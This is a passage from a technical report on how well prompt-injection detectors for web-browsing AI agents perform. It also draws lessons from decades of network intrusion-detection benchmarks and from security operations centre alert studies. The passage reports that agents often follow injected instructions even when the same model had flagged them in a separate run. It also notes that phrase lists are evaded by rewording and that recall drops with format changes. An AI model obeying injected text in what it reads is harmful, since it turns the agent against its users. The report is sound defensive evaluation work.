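Google also began by searching for phrases, and most of the first matches were harmless. Many came from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the surrounding document, and people reviewed the results. An agent that does research for a security team will read many such articles, and they could trigger the over-flagging described earlier.

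Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured this problem on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss it in public threads. They searched a month of threads for 3,721 phrases. After they removed text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. Ordinary English such as "return exactly" accounted for 53 of the false positives. Another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of detectors and similar tools. The phrase list was right 6% of the time on GitHub, compared with about 43% for a similar list on crawled pages.

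Nakibly and Babo then searched for hidden text instead of specific wording. Khodayari and colleagues had suggested concealment as a useful signal, since about 87% of their injections were invisible to human visitors. But it can be a weak signal where hidden text is common, as on GitHub. Of 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, 4.9 million contained text that a human reader would not see. Only 2,281 of these addressed an AI agent, so a detector that flagged all hidden text would be right about once in 2,150 flags.

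Two thirds of the 2,281 came from projects that used hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or one for every 3.3 million items. Whether a hidden note is an attack often depends on who wrote it and whose agent reads it, and a detector that sees only the text doesn't have that information.

### Pages that a working agent read

A crawl can measure how common injections are, but it can't show which pages agents read. The main source for those pages is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that started from pages a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent already had a classifier for prompt injections. The team kept every page that this classifier flagged, about 603,000, and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. That gave 1,152,315 candidates,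 or 1,092,957 without duplicates.

Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then each judged twice whether every candidate contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent from its task. Chen and colleagues kept a page if at least four of the six votes were yes, which left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%.

If the votes are right, the live classifier's precision on distinct pages was at most 10.7%, so at least about nine in ten of its flags on those pages were false. This limit comes from the published counts and assumes that the classifier had flagged all 58,036 confirmed pages and all 59,358 duplicates. It would then have flagged 603,000 − 59,358 = 543,642 distinct pages, and its precision would be 58,036 ÷ 543,642, or 10.7%. Any other split of the duplicates or the confirmed pages gives a lower figure. The 5.3% figure is not the classifier's precision, because nearly half of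 the candidates came from the text patterns.

The votes may be wrong. With a different prompt, GPT-5.5 flagged about a fifth of the clean pages in the finished benchmark. Four votes require at least two models to agree, but models can make the same mistake. The true limit is below 10.7% if the votes confirmed harmless pages as injections, and higher if they rejected real injections.

The classifier may have had a low FPR despite its low precision. The team did not publish the total number of pages the agent read, so nobody can calculate the FPR from these figures. If precision was near the limit and prevalence was 8 per million, as in the crawl, the FPR would have been at most about 1 in 15,000, far below that of any detector in the benchmark's own tests. Either the deployed classifier was very strict, or the agent's pages contained many more injections than crawled pages do, or both.

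### How the benchmark pairs attacked and clean pages

To protect users' privacy, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each page with invented names and new prose, while keeping the injection word for word. They made two versions of each rewritten page, with and without the injection. Each version exists as HTML, as Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), as an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that browsers give to screen readers) and as a screenshot. After several rounds of checks, 32,187 pairs from the agent's pages remained, and another 6,488 came from an earlier benchmark. The team set aside 9,175 of these 38,675 pairs for testing.

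In most detector tests, a classifier can succeed by recognising the topic or source of a page, as Fomin's probes partly did. The pairing prevents this because the clean page has the same topic and source as the injected one. However, the clean pages are all copies of pages on which somebody had planted an injection, mostly news sites, blogs, shared documents and forums, so they do not represent ordinary browsing. A detector may err more or less often on a weather forecast or a bank's help page.

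The attacked pages were also selected. An injection that both the classifier and the text patterns missed never became a candidate, so the benchmark measures recall only on injections that existing tools could find. About 96% of the injections are explicit instructions. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some detectors catch explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely fail on attacks without them, such as a form field that lures an agent into entering personal data. Such attacks are also the most likely to be missing from the candidates.

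The injections appear in very different places from those in the crawl. About 8% of the pairs have the injection somewhere a human visitor would not normally see, such as a comment or hidden form field. This must be partly because agents read documents and forum posts in which the injection is ordinary text. Another reason is that the team required each injection to appear in all four forms, including the screenshot, and moved those that did not.

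### Results in three text formats

Sixteen general models received each test page with the same detection prompt and without the user's task. The table gives results for seven of them and for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the team trained on the other 29,500 pairs. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and FPR, from which recall can be calculated. Because half the pages are attacks, recall equals 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR. The recalls for Claude Opus 5.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are approximate because some pages had no valid answer.

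| Detector | FPR, HTML | FPR, Markdown | FPR, accessibility tree | Recall, HTML | Recall, Markdown | Recall, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | 7.40% | 5.77% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
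| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 27.6% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 11% | 16% | 14% |

The newest models either raise many false alarms or miss many attacks. GPT-6 Astra has the best F1 of the general models in all three formats but wrongly flags about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 wrongly flags about one in 25 and misses about a fifth of the attacks. The models had to answer yes or no, which gives only one operating point for each, so the table can't show whether Astra would beat Opus 5.5 at the same false positive rate.

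The prompt also affects the false positive rate. While building the benchmark, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that every clean page was benign in every format. With the detection prompt, the same model flagged between 21% and 28% of those pages.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so its false positive rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The rate is 6.5% on the pages it answered, but 23.6% if a refusal counts as a flag. An operator who blocks any page without a clear verdict would have the 23.6% rate.

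BrowseSafe-Guard has a higher F1 than every general model, and it comes close to the strongest on recall with far fewer false alarms. Its test was also easier, because it had trained on pages from the same collection, with the same rewriting and many of the same kinds of injection, whereas the general models had only a prompt. Most of the team work for Perplexity, an AI search company that makes a browser agent, and the deployed agent, which *BrowseSafe++* does not name, is presumably Perplexity's own. The team therefore supplied the pages, chose the attacks and built the winning detector. The figures are closer to results from a random split than to results on a new source, though this doesn't make them wrong.

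Error rates changed with a page's format even when its content stayed the same. BrowseSafe-Guard's false positive rate was more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, with a threshold the team set separately for each format. This gap is smaller than the one Liu found between web pages and tool records, which also differed in content. Screenshots had a larger effect on some models. The share of attacks that GPT-5.4 nano caught fell from about 95% on HTML to 25% on screenshots, and its false positive rate fell from 48% to 7%.

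Converting a page from HTML to Markdown also lowered recall, by 4 points for commands to ignore earlier instructions and by 14 to 16 points for several other attack types. One of those types, role manipulation, gives the agent a new identity. Role manipulation grew from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. A detector that reads Markdown could therefore lose recall over a year because the mix of attacks changed, even if no attacker studied the detector.

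### Precision at realistic prevalence

Half the test pages are attacks, so a classifier with a high false positive rate (FPR) can still have high precision on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra has 91.10% accuracy and a 14.32% FPR on HTML, so its recall is 2 × 0.9110 − 1 + 0.1432 = 0.965 and its precision is 0.965 ÷ (0.965 + 0.1432), or 87%.

At the same error rates, on a million pages with 8 injections, Astra would catch 7.7 of the 8 and wrongly flag about 143,200 clean pages, so one flag in about 18,500 would be real. The next table applies the precision formula given earlier to other detectors and other prevalences. The strict version of BrowseSafe-Guard uses a higher threshold that the team chose in advance, which gave an FPR of 0.83% on HTML and a recall of about 97%.

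| Detector, on HTML | Half the pages are attacks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 1 flag in 18,500 is real |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 17% | 1.9% | 1 in 6,300 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 99% | 42% | 6.8% | 1 in 1,700 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, strict | 99% | 54% | 10.5% | 1 in 1,100 |

The last column combines prevalence from one set of pages with error rates from another, so it illustrates the scale of the problem and does not forecast any agent's precision. Both inputs may be too pessimistic, because the crawl figure is a lower bound and pages that resemble the surroundings of an injection may be harder to classify than average. If prevalence were ten times as high and Astra's FPR on ordinary pages were a tenth of the measured rate, about one flag in 185 would be real, a hundredfold improvement that would still leave most people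 learning to ignore the flags.

If 8 in every million pages contain an attack, a detector's false positive rate can be at most 8 in a million for half of its flags to be real. The benchmark has only 9,175 clean test pages, too few to show that a detector meets this limit. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise about 40 false alarms for every real attack it flagged. Showing that the rate is no higher than 8 in a million would take about 375,000 clean pages without a false alarm.

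The keyword search of Common Crawl did achieve an FPR of that order, with a precision of 48%. On the same pages, the best detector in the table would have been right about once in 1,100 flags. Most of the injections that researchers have found on the public web are copies of a few templates, and for those, matching exact phrases produces far fewer false alarms than using a general model. Exact matching is of little use against attackers who avoid the listed phrases.

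Chen and colleagues also tested how false alarms affect task completion when a detector blocks pages. They put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced each flagged page with a notice. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean Markdown pages, and the share of completed tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Nearly every false alarm therefore made a task fail, whereas an agent can often do without a lost confirmation message. On attacked pages, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal in 4.0% of tasks without the detector and 1.4% with it.

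If these rates held at 8 attacked pages per million and every task needed one page, then over five million tasks blocking would prevent about one successful attack and make about 330,000 legitimate tasks fail. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attack would have done, since a stolen password does more harm than an unanswered question. The calculation covers only injections that people had already planted. An automated attacker that could revise its text after each failure succeeded in more than three quarters of tasks against most of the agents.

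### Models that detect an injection and still follow it

Detecting an injection helps only if something acts on the detection. Chen and colleagues tested whether fifteen of their models ignored the injections they could recognise. Each model classified the Markdown version of an attacked page and, in a separate run, carried out the user's task on that page. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the model had followed the injection.

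The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. Their average recall on Markdown, derived as before, is about 78%, so they had flagged the injections they followed nearly as often as injections in general. The comparison is rough because models that followed more injections count for more in the 74%, but it gives little reason to think that most of these cases occurred because the model failed to recognise the injection.

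The models differed widely in how often they flagged an injection and still followed it, and their order on this measure did not match their order on recall. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 98% of the attacked Markdown pages, but it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of the pages with valid results. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 15.8%, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's failures were mostly of the more obvious kind, with the model missing the injection and following it on 19.0% of pages.

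The judge was instructed to count any movement towards what the injection asked as "following", including a change of tone or format or an attempted tool call that matched it. In a stricter test, which required the attacker's whole goal to be achieved, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2% of tasks. The task prompt also included an instruction to complete everything without pausing for confirmation, which may have encouraged compliance.

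Khodayari and colleagues saw the same behaviour within a single answer. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. Six is a small number, but nobody had asked the models to look for injections. *BrowseSafe++* obtained the verdict in a separate run and did not give it to the model during its task, so the 74% does not measure how often a model would follow an injection after an explicit warning.

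## Evidence from intrusion detection: other datasets, other networks and live alerts

Prompt-injection detectors are only a few years old, but researchers have tested network intrusion detectors on public benchmarks since the late 1990s. They have also documented flaws in those benchmarks, tested detectors on other networks and analyzed the alert logs of a working security team.

### The DARPA evaluations

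MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large evaluations of intrusion detectors for DARPA, in 1998 and 1999. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second, in which eight research groups entered 18 systems. Because the laboratory could not attack a working air base or publish its traffic, it built an isolated network on which programs imitated hundreds of users sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. Participants had three weeks of this traffic for tuning their systems and two more weeks for the test. The traffic contained over 200 instances of 58 types of attack.

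The 1998 evaluators counted false alarms per day. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) traces this choice to concern for analysts' time. The evaluators thought that hundreds of false alarms a day made a detector almost unusable, however many attacks it caught. Most later researchers reported the FPR instead, because it is proportional to the daily count as long as the volume of traffic stays the same. The test network carried about 411 megabytes a day, and the network in Erbacher's staffing calculation took in about 6,000 times as much. If false alarms grew in proportion to traffic, ten a day on the first network would become about 60,000 a day on the second.

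With at most ten false alarms a day, the best system in each attack category caught 72% of old attacks on average, but only 19% of new ones. Every system missed all instances of ten attack types. Lippmann and colleagues thought this weakness depended little on the details of their test, because they could trace the misses to specific causes, such as a missing rule or a protocol the system did not read.

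They were more cautious about false alarms and warned that the rates they measured might not match those at any real site. They had set the frequency of suspicious words in the simulated emails and sessions so that false alarm rates would resemble those of ASIM, a system the Air Force then used. That makes the traffic a reasonable test for a detector that looks for the same words, but not necessarily for one that looks at packet headers.

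In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their data. They gave no evidence that the synthetic traffic would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. He also criticised the low traffic volume and the absence of the malformed packets found on real networks. Two researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology later answered some of the many questions he left open.

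### A detector that reads one byte

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) presents a detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur, and during the test it raises an alarm at any other value.

The best version read the third byte of the sender's address and found 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. The top four systems in 1999 had found 40% to 55%, so this detector would have been competitive. Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and repeated the test.

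| Byte examined | Attacks found, simulated | False alarms, simulated | Attacks found, mixed | False alarms, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

In the simulation, only 29 outside addresses opened connections during two attack-free weeks, so an attacker's address was usually new. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses. After training on the mixed traffic, the detector had presumably seen every value of the third byte, so it could no longer raise an alarm.

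Time to live is a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one. In many attack packets, it was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this is because the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different machines. Seven unrelated attacks had a value of 253 or 126, neither of which occurred in the training traffic. A detector could find these attacks from those values alone, much as a prompt classifier could use the password shared by all the Mosscap attacks. The simulated background traffic had only 9 of the 256 possible values, while the real traffic had 177.

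The version that read the destination port found the same number of attacks in both tests, but its false alarms rose from none to 1,664. For the version that read time to live, recall fell and false alarms rose.

More serious detectors lost less of their performance. LERAD, which learns rules about connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic, with a limit of 100 false alarms in each test. Mahoney and Chan judged whether each detection had a plausible cause. For example, an unfamiliar sender's address is a good reason to flag an attack that forges addresses but a poor reason to flag an attack on a public web server, where new visitors are normal. In the mixed traffic, LERAD lost 33 of its 38 implausible detections but also 24 of its 49 plausible ones. Removing artefacts therefore explains only part of the fall, because the greater variety of real traffic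 also hid attacks that LERAD had detected for good reasons.

SPADE flags rare combinations of addresses and ports. In its default mode, which ignores the sender's address, it found 8 attacks in the simulated traffic and between 7 and 9 in three mixed sets, so its recall was very low but about the same in both kinds of traffic.

The mixed data also had weaknesses, since all its real traffic came from one server and included at least 33 suspicious web requests that the test treated as harmless. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the original DARPA data was still widely used although its artefacts were well known.

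### Why anomaly detection struggles outside the laboratory

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it, so in principle it can find attacks nobody has seen before. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few working networks used such detectors after years of research, even though machine learning had succeeded at tasks like recommending products and filtering spam.

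Their main answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that do not. An anomaly detector trains mostly on normal traffic and treats everything else as suspicious. This works in a closed world, where the training data cover all normal behaviour, but harmless traffic on a real network keeps taking new forms. In Mahoney and Chan's data, for example, more than half of the real server's visitor addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording.

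Sommer and Paxson also argue that errors have more serious consequences in security than in most other applications. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can do serious damage. They also describe a "semantic gap" between the detector's output, which shows that traffic is unusual, and what the operator needs to know, which is whether it is harmful. For example, a new backup server produces unusual traffic but is no threat. Finally, sound evaluation is difficult because few organisations can publish real traffic, and because attackers adapt.

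They did not conclude that machine learning is useless for this work. Stanford lecture slides that draw on their paper advise developers to narrow a system's scope, classify known kinds of activity instead of looking for outliers, and add up features over suitable intervals. The slides also suggest using machine learning to discover which features matter, then building an ordinary detector from them.

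Supervised classifiers, which train on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, have also done badly on unfamiliar networks, so the advice to classify known activity does not fully solve the problem.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

An early case is the 1999 KDD Cup, a machine-learning contest that used the 1998 DARPA data, converted into a table of connections. Contestants did poorly on two categories of attack, in which an outsider gains access to a machine or an ordinary user gains administrator rights. Iannacone and Bridges summarise a later analysis by Sabhnani and Serpen, who found that the training and test examples in these categories were too different for any machine-learning method to succeed. When Sabhnani and Serpen merged the two sets and used five-fold cross-validation, the same methods did far better. Fomin measured the same effect of a random split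 for prompt attacks.

Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested seven models on four benchmark datasets. No model generalised to all of them. A model could do well when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but fail when the two were swapped. Layeghy and Portmann mainly blame features that match the label closely in one dataset but not in another. Overall, models trained without attack labels generalised better than those trained with them, which qualifies Sommer and Paxson's preference for classification over outlier detection.

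In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained four kinds of classifier on two widely used datasets, CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and on corrected versions of both. Classification was nearly perfect when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but accuracy across datasets was close to chance except for a few combinations of attack and dataset. This drop was larger than most in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity helped create both CICIDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so the test data did not come from a completely unrelated source.

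These experiments are strong evidence that a detector's results depend on the dataset, so a result from one dataset should not be quoted as a property of the detector. They are weaker evidence about how detectors perform on working networks, because researchers staged the attacks in these datasets.

### Errors in labels, features and scoring

Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector appear better or worse than it is. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) re-examined the raw traffic behind CICIDS2017 and found problems in how its creators had generated attacks, grouped packets into connections, calculated features and assigned labels. For instance, the software closed its record of a connection at the first packet that signalled the end, so the last few packets became a separate record with misleading features. The researchers rebuilt or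 relabelled more than 20% of the records.

Classifiers scored better on the corrected CICIDS2017 data, so some of their apparent errors had been errors in the dataset. However, better scores within one dataset are not evidence of better transfer. Cantone and colleagues included corrected datasets, and their main finding was still poor transfer.

Other high scores come from shortcuts, where a classifier relies on accidental features of its dataset. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) found such shortcuts in several published classifiers using a tool they built called Trustee. It trains a small decision tree to imitate a complicated classifier, so that a person can see which features drive the decisions. The tree only approximates the original classifier, but researchers can use it to identify a suspected shortcut and then test for it with new traffic.

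Similar doubts apply to detectors that use handwritten rules. In *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives*, Ficke, Schweitzer and colleagues (2019) ran Snort, a popular rule-based detector, with its default rules on a dataset from the University of New Brunswick. The dataset's documentation describes an attack through a malicious PDF file, but the labels mark that traffic as harmless. Detecting the attack would therefore have counted as a false positive.

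The same test shows how a scoring rule can make recall look higher than it is. The dataset contained 62 records of SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into an input field. Snort raised alerts on four of them, which would be a recall of 6.5% if any alert counted as a detection. But all four alerts were about unusually small packets, which are not a sign of SQL injection, so Ficke and colleagues counted the attack as missed.

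The DARPA scoring had the same problem, because any alert for the right machine at about the right time counted as a detection. In another mode, SPADE was credited with detecting six attacks in the simulated traffic. Five of them produced none of the packets that SPADE examines, so Mahoney and Chan considered those detections probable coincidences.

### Testing in time order

A random split of a dataset collected over several years lets a detector train on attacks newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in Android malware detection, where published F1 scores had reached 0.99, and sets three conditions for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. In each period, the malicious and benign apps must date from the same time, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of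 malware in the test data must be realistic.

They summarise the result with the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is a score such as F1 in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × the sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2

If a classifier's F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive periods, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.7. A classifier with a steady F1 of 0.7 would have the same AUT, so an operator deciding when to retrain also needs the individual values.

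On about 129,000 apps spanning three years, the published methods did much worse under these conditions than their original F1 scores had suggested. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner trained a classifier on one year of apps, and its F1 score on new apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then developed a method that picks new apps with uncertain classifications for analysts to label and retrains the classifier on them. It missed less malware and raised fewer false alarms than earlier methods that used the same amount of labelling.

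F1 alone cannot show whether lower recall or a higher FPR caused the decline. The speed of the decline is also specific to Android apps, whose developers must adapt to new versions of the operating system and to app-store checks. The DARPA test data came from later weeks than the training data, but the test's creators decided what changed between them, so the test could not measure how quickly real traffic changes.

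### Four years of alerts at one operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. This SOC has nine members and protects a network with more than 17,000 users. Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The researchers also obtained the investigators' reports on 11 attacks that succeeded in those years.

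For December 2020 to July 2022, Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack, which compromised a system or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt, which failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger, a correct match with an innocent explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

For the same detector and traffic, the precision of these alerts depends on what counts as correct. It is 0.008% if only successful attacks count. Adding failed attacks raises it to 27.4%, and adding benign triggers raises it to 76.3%.

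The results also depend on how alerts are counted. All 1,114 alerts in the first row came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one attack, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. If each attack is counted once, the monitor made three correct detections in 19 months. The software also merges many scanning alerts into one, and when the team separated them by target, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million.

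Most benign triggers came from circumstances particular to this organisation. About 2.7 million came from outside companies that the SOC had hired to test its defences. Another 1.4 million came from hosting websites for partner institutions, which looks like a compromised machine. Some 2.6 million only reported problems such as logging failures. An organisation with the same rules but no partner websites would have a different number of unwanted alerts.

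Alert volume at this one site also fell, from about 135,000 a day before September 2020 to about 25,000 a day in the later period, so the average for either period would have been a poor forecast for the other. A wave of botnet scanning had inflated the first figure, and the SOC had improved its rules by the second period.

The categories are less certain than their exact counts make them seem. Yang and colleagues treated an alert as an attack attempt if the SOC's automatic system had blocked its source and they knew of no innocent explanation. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking. The unknown alerts may include failed attacks, innocent activity, errors and successful attacks that nobody noticed.

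The monitor raised relevant alerts for 7 of the 11 successful attacks, a recall of 64% (95% interval about 31% to 89%). The true recall is probably lower, because the list leaves out attacks that nobody discovered. Most of the alerts came after the break-in, when the intruder did something noisy such as scanning. In the database case, the monitor raised no alert before or during the compromise that day, although the same attacker had set off five scanning alerts a month earlier. The monitor missed intruders who used a stolen account to copy a few files or send a small number of phishing emails.

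Recall also improved when the SOC learned from a miss. In one missed attack, an intruder used a stolen account to run cryptocurrency mining software. The SOC added a rule for this activity, and the rule later caught someone mining from an internal account.

The study covers only network alerts from one SOC, and research networks are more open than most company networks, so its exact percentages should not be applied elsewhere. It does show that a benchmark with only two labels, benign and malicious, can leave out distinctions that affect most of a working system's alerts. Yang and colleagues recommend separate labels for failed attacks and benign triggers, and tests in which successful attacks are as rare as one in 10,000.

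### Two meanings of "false positive"

Security staff often say that nearly all their alerts are false positives. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. The title comes from an analyst who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

This 99% is one minus precision, not the FPR. If a network had a thousand harmless connections for every alert, the FPR per connection would be only about 0.1% even if every alert were false. Erbacher found the same confusion over "detection rate", which some authors use for recall and others for precision.

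Analysts also use the word "false" differently from statisticians. The interviewees distinguished a false alarm, where no security event occurred, from a benign trigger, where the rule matched what it was designed to match but the organisation has a legitimate reason for what it found. One example was a rule that correctly reports outdated versions of Java at many companies, which keep them because older software needs them. Such an alert is a true positive if the rule is meant to find outdated Java, but a false positive if it is meant to find attacks.

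Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the reported 99% false positives are benign triggers, and that the figure does not measure how well the tools work. Their evidence is what analysts told them, at SOCs that agreed to take part. Yang and colleagues' counts support this conclusion for one network, where at least 49% of alerts were benign triggers and at most 24% were plain errors, even if every unknown alert is counted as an error. The distinction between benign triggers and errors may also explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem.

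Some cases do not fit neatly into either category. An interviewee described a customer who sells a product called a "drop table", probably a folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. The rule matched the intended words but was too crude to distinguish the product from the command. According to the interviewee, the SOC could not simply turn the rule off. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes a great deal of unnecessary work to such unspecific rules, and describes machine-learning filters applied to the resulting alerts as an "end of pipe" solution.

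A benign trigger may also appear without any change to the detector. Analysts at one SOC saw a large amount of unfamiliar traffic and asked the networking team about it, but the team could not explain it. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them.

Because of these differences, reported percentages are hard to compare. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, one practitioner said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were legitimate. Erbacher cites a survey of executives at large companies in which 52% of alerts were false positives. We can't tell whether the detectors differed or only the definitions of a false positive did, unless we know whether these figures count failed attacks and benign triggers as false.

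### What carries over to prompt injection

Mahoney and Chan's one-byte test has a direct equivalent for prompt-injection benchmarks. Before trusting a high score, an evaluator can try a detector that uses only a document's length, its file format or whether it contains one particular character. If this detector scores well, the benchmark has an artefact that a more complex classifier could also rely on. A program that plants attacks in existing documents can easily create such an artefact, for instance by always adding a line break before the attack.

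Yang and colleagues' categories also apply to injection detection, with small changes. An injection that an agent reads and ignores is an attack attempt. A security article that quotes an injection resembles a benign trigger, and so does a company's test of its own agent. An operator who reports that "99% of flags were false" needs to say which of these cases the figure includes.

The inputs are less alike. Network protocols define where each field begins and which values it may take. The time-to-live field, for example, can have only 256 values, so a designer can list them all. Even so, Mahoney and Chan's real traffic contained non-zero values in fields that should have been empty, and a web request header spelled "Connnection". No specification limits what an honest author may write in a web page or email, so the range of harmless text is probably harder to cover. Some tool outputs are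 closer to network traffic. If a weather service always returns a temperature, a time and a place, its harmless outputs should stay similar until the software changes. A program can also reject a paragraph of prose in the temperature field without a classifier.

Rules for known attacks carry over less well. Snort's guidance is to write rules that describe the vulnerability instead of one way of exploiting it, because an attacker can vary the exploit. If a program fails when a particular field is too long, a rule can check the length and catch every variant. One of the Snort rules that missed the SQL injections looked only for the text "1=1", which is common in such attacks but unnecessary. In prompt injection, the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, and a rule has no equivalent field length or forbidden value to check. A phrase list therefore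 has the same weakness as the "1=1" rule, because an attacker can use different wording.

Exceptions for trusted sources are also riskier for agents. An operations centre can list the addresses of its own scanners and ignore their alerts. An agent's operator might want to exempt the company mailbox or a shared document in the same way, but outsiders can often add text to these.

It can be easier to tell whether an attack succeeded against an agent than against a network. The SOC in Illinois needed 53 days on average to investigate a successful attack, partly because analysts had to connect separate logs by hand. An agent's log can show the injected text next to the tool calls that followed it. If the text asks for a payment to a certain account and the next call makes that payment, a reviewer can quickly label the attack successful. Labeling is harder when the injection only changes the wording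 of a summary, because there is no suspicious tool call to find.

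## Estimating error rates from unlabelled live traffic

An operator can record every output an agent reads and every score the detector gives, but hardly any of those outputs will have a label. Staff might have time to read fifty of a day's million outputs. How they choose those fifty mostly determines what they can learn about recall and the FPR.

### The flag rate as a ceiling

The flag rate f can be measured without labels. It is a weighted average of recall R and the FPR F, by the formula used earlier to estimate prevalence, f = πR + (1 − π)F. If the detector flags attacks at least as often as benign inputs, F is therefore at most f, whatever the prevalence π. For example, if such a detector flagged 0.2% of last month's tool outputs, its FPR on those outputs was at most 0.2%.

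Setting a lower limit on the false positive rate (FPR) requires some idea of how common attacks are. If attacks make up a share π of all inputs, correct flags can make up at most π, so the FPR is at least (f − π) ÷ (1 − π), where f is the flag rate. With a flag rate of 0.2% and a prevalence of at most 1 in 10,000, the FPR must be between 0.19% and 0.20%. If prevalence could be as high as 0.2%, the lower limit is zero, because every flag might be a real attack.

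The ceiling applies to the average over everything the agent read, so one tool can have a very high rate even when the average is low. Calculating the flag rate separately for each tool takes little extra work and usually reveals such a tool.

### Constitutional Classifiers in production

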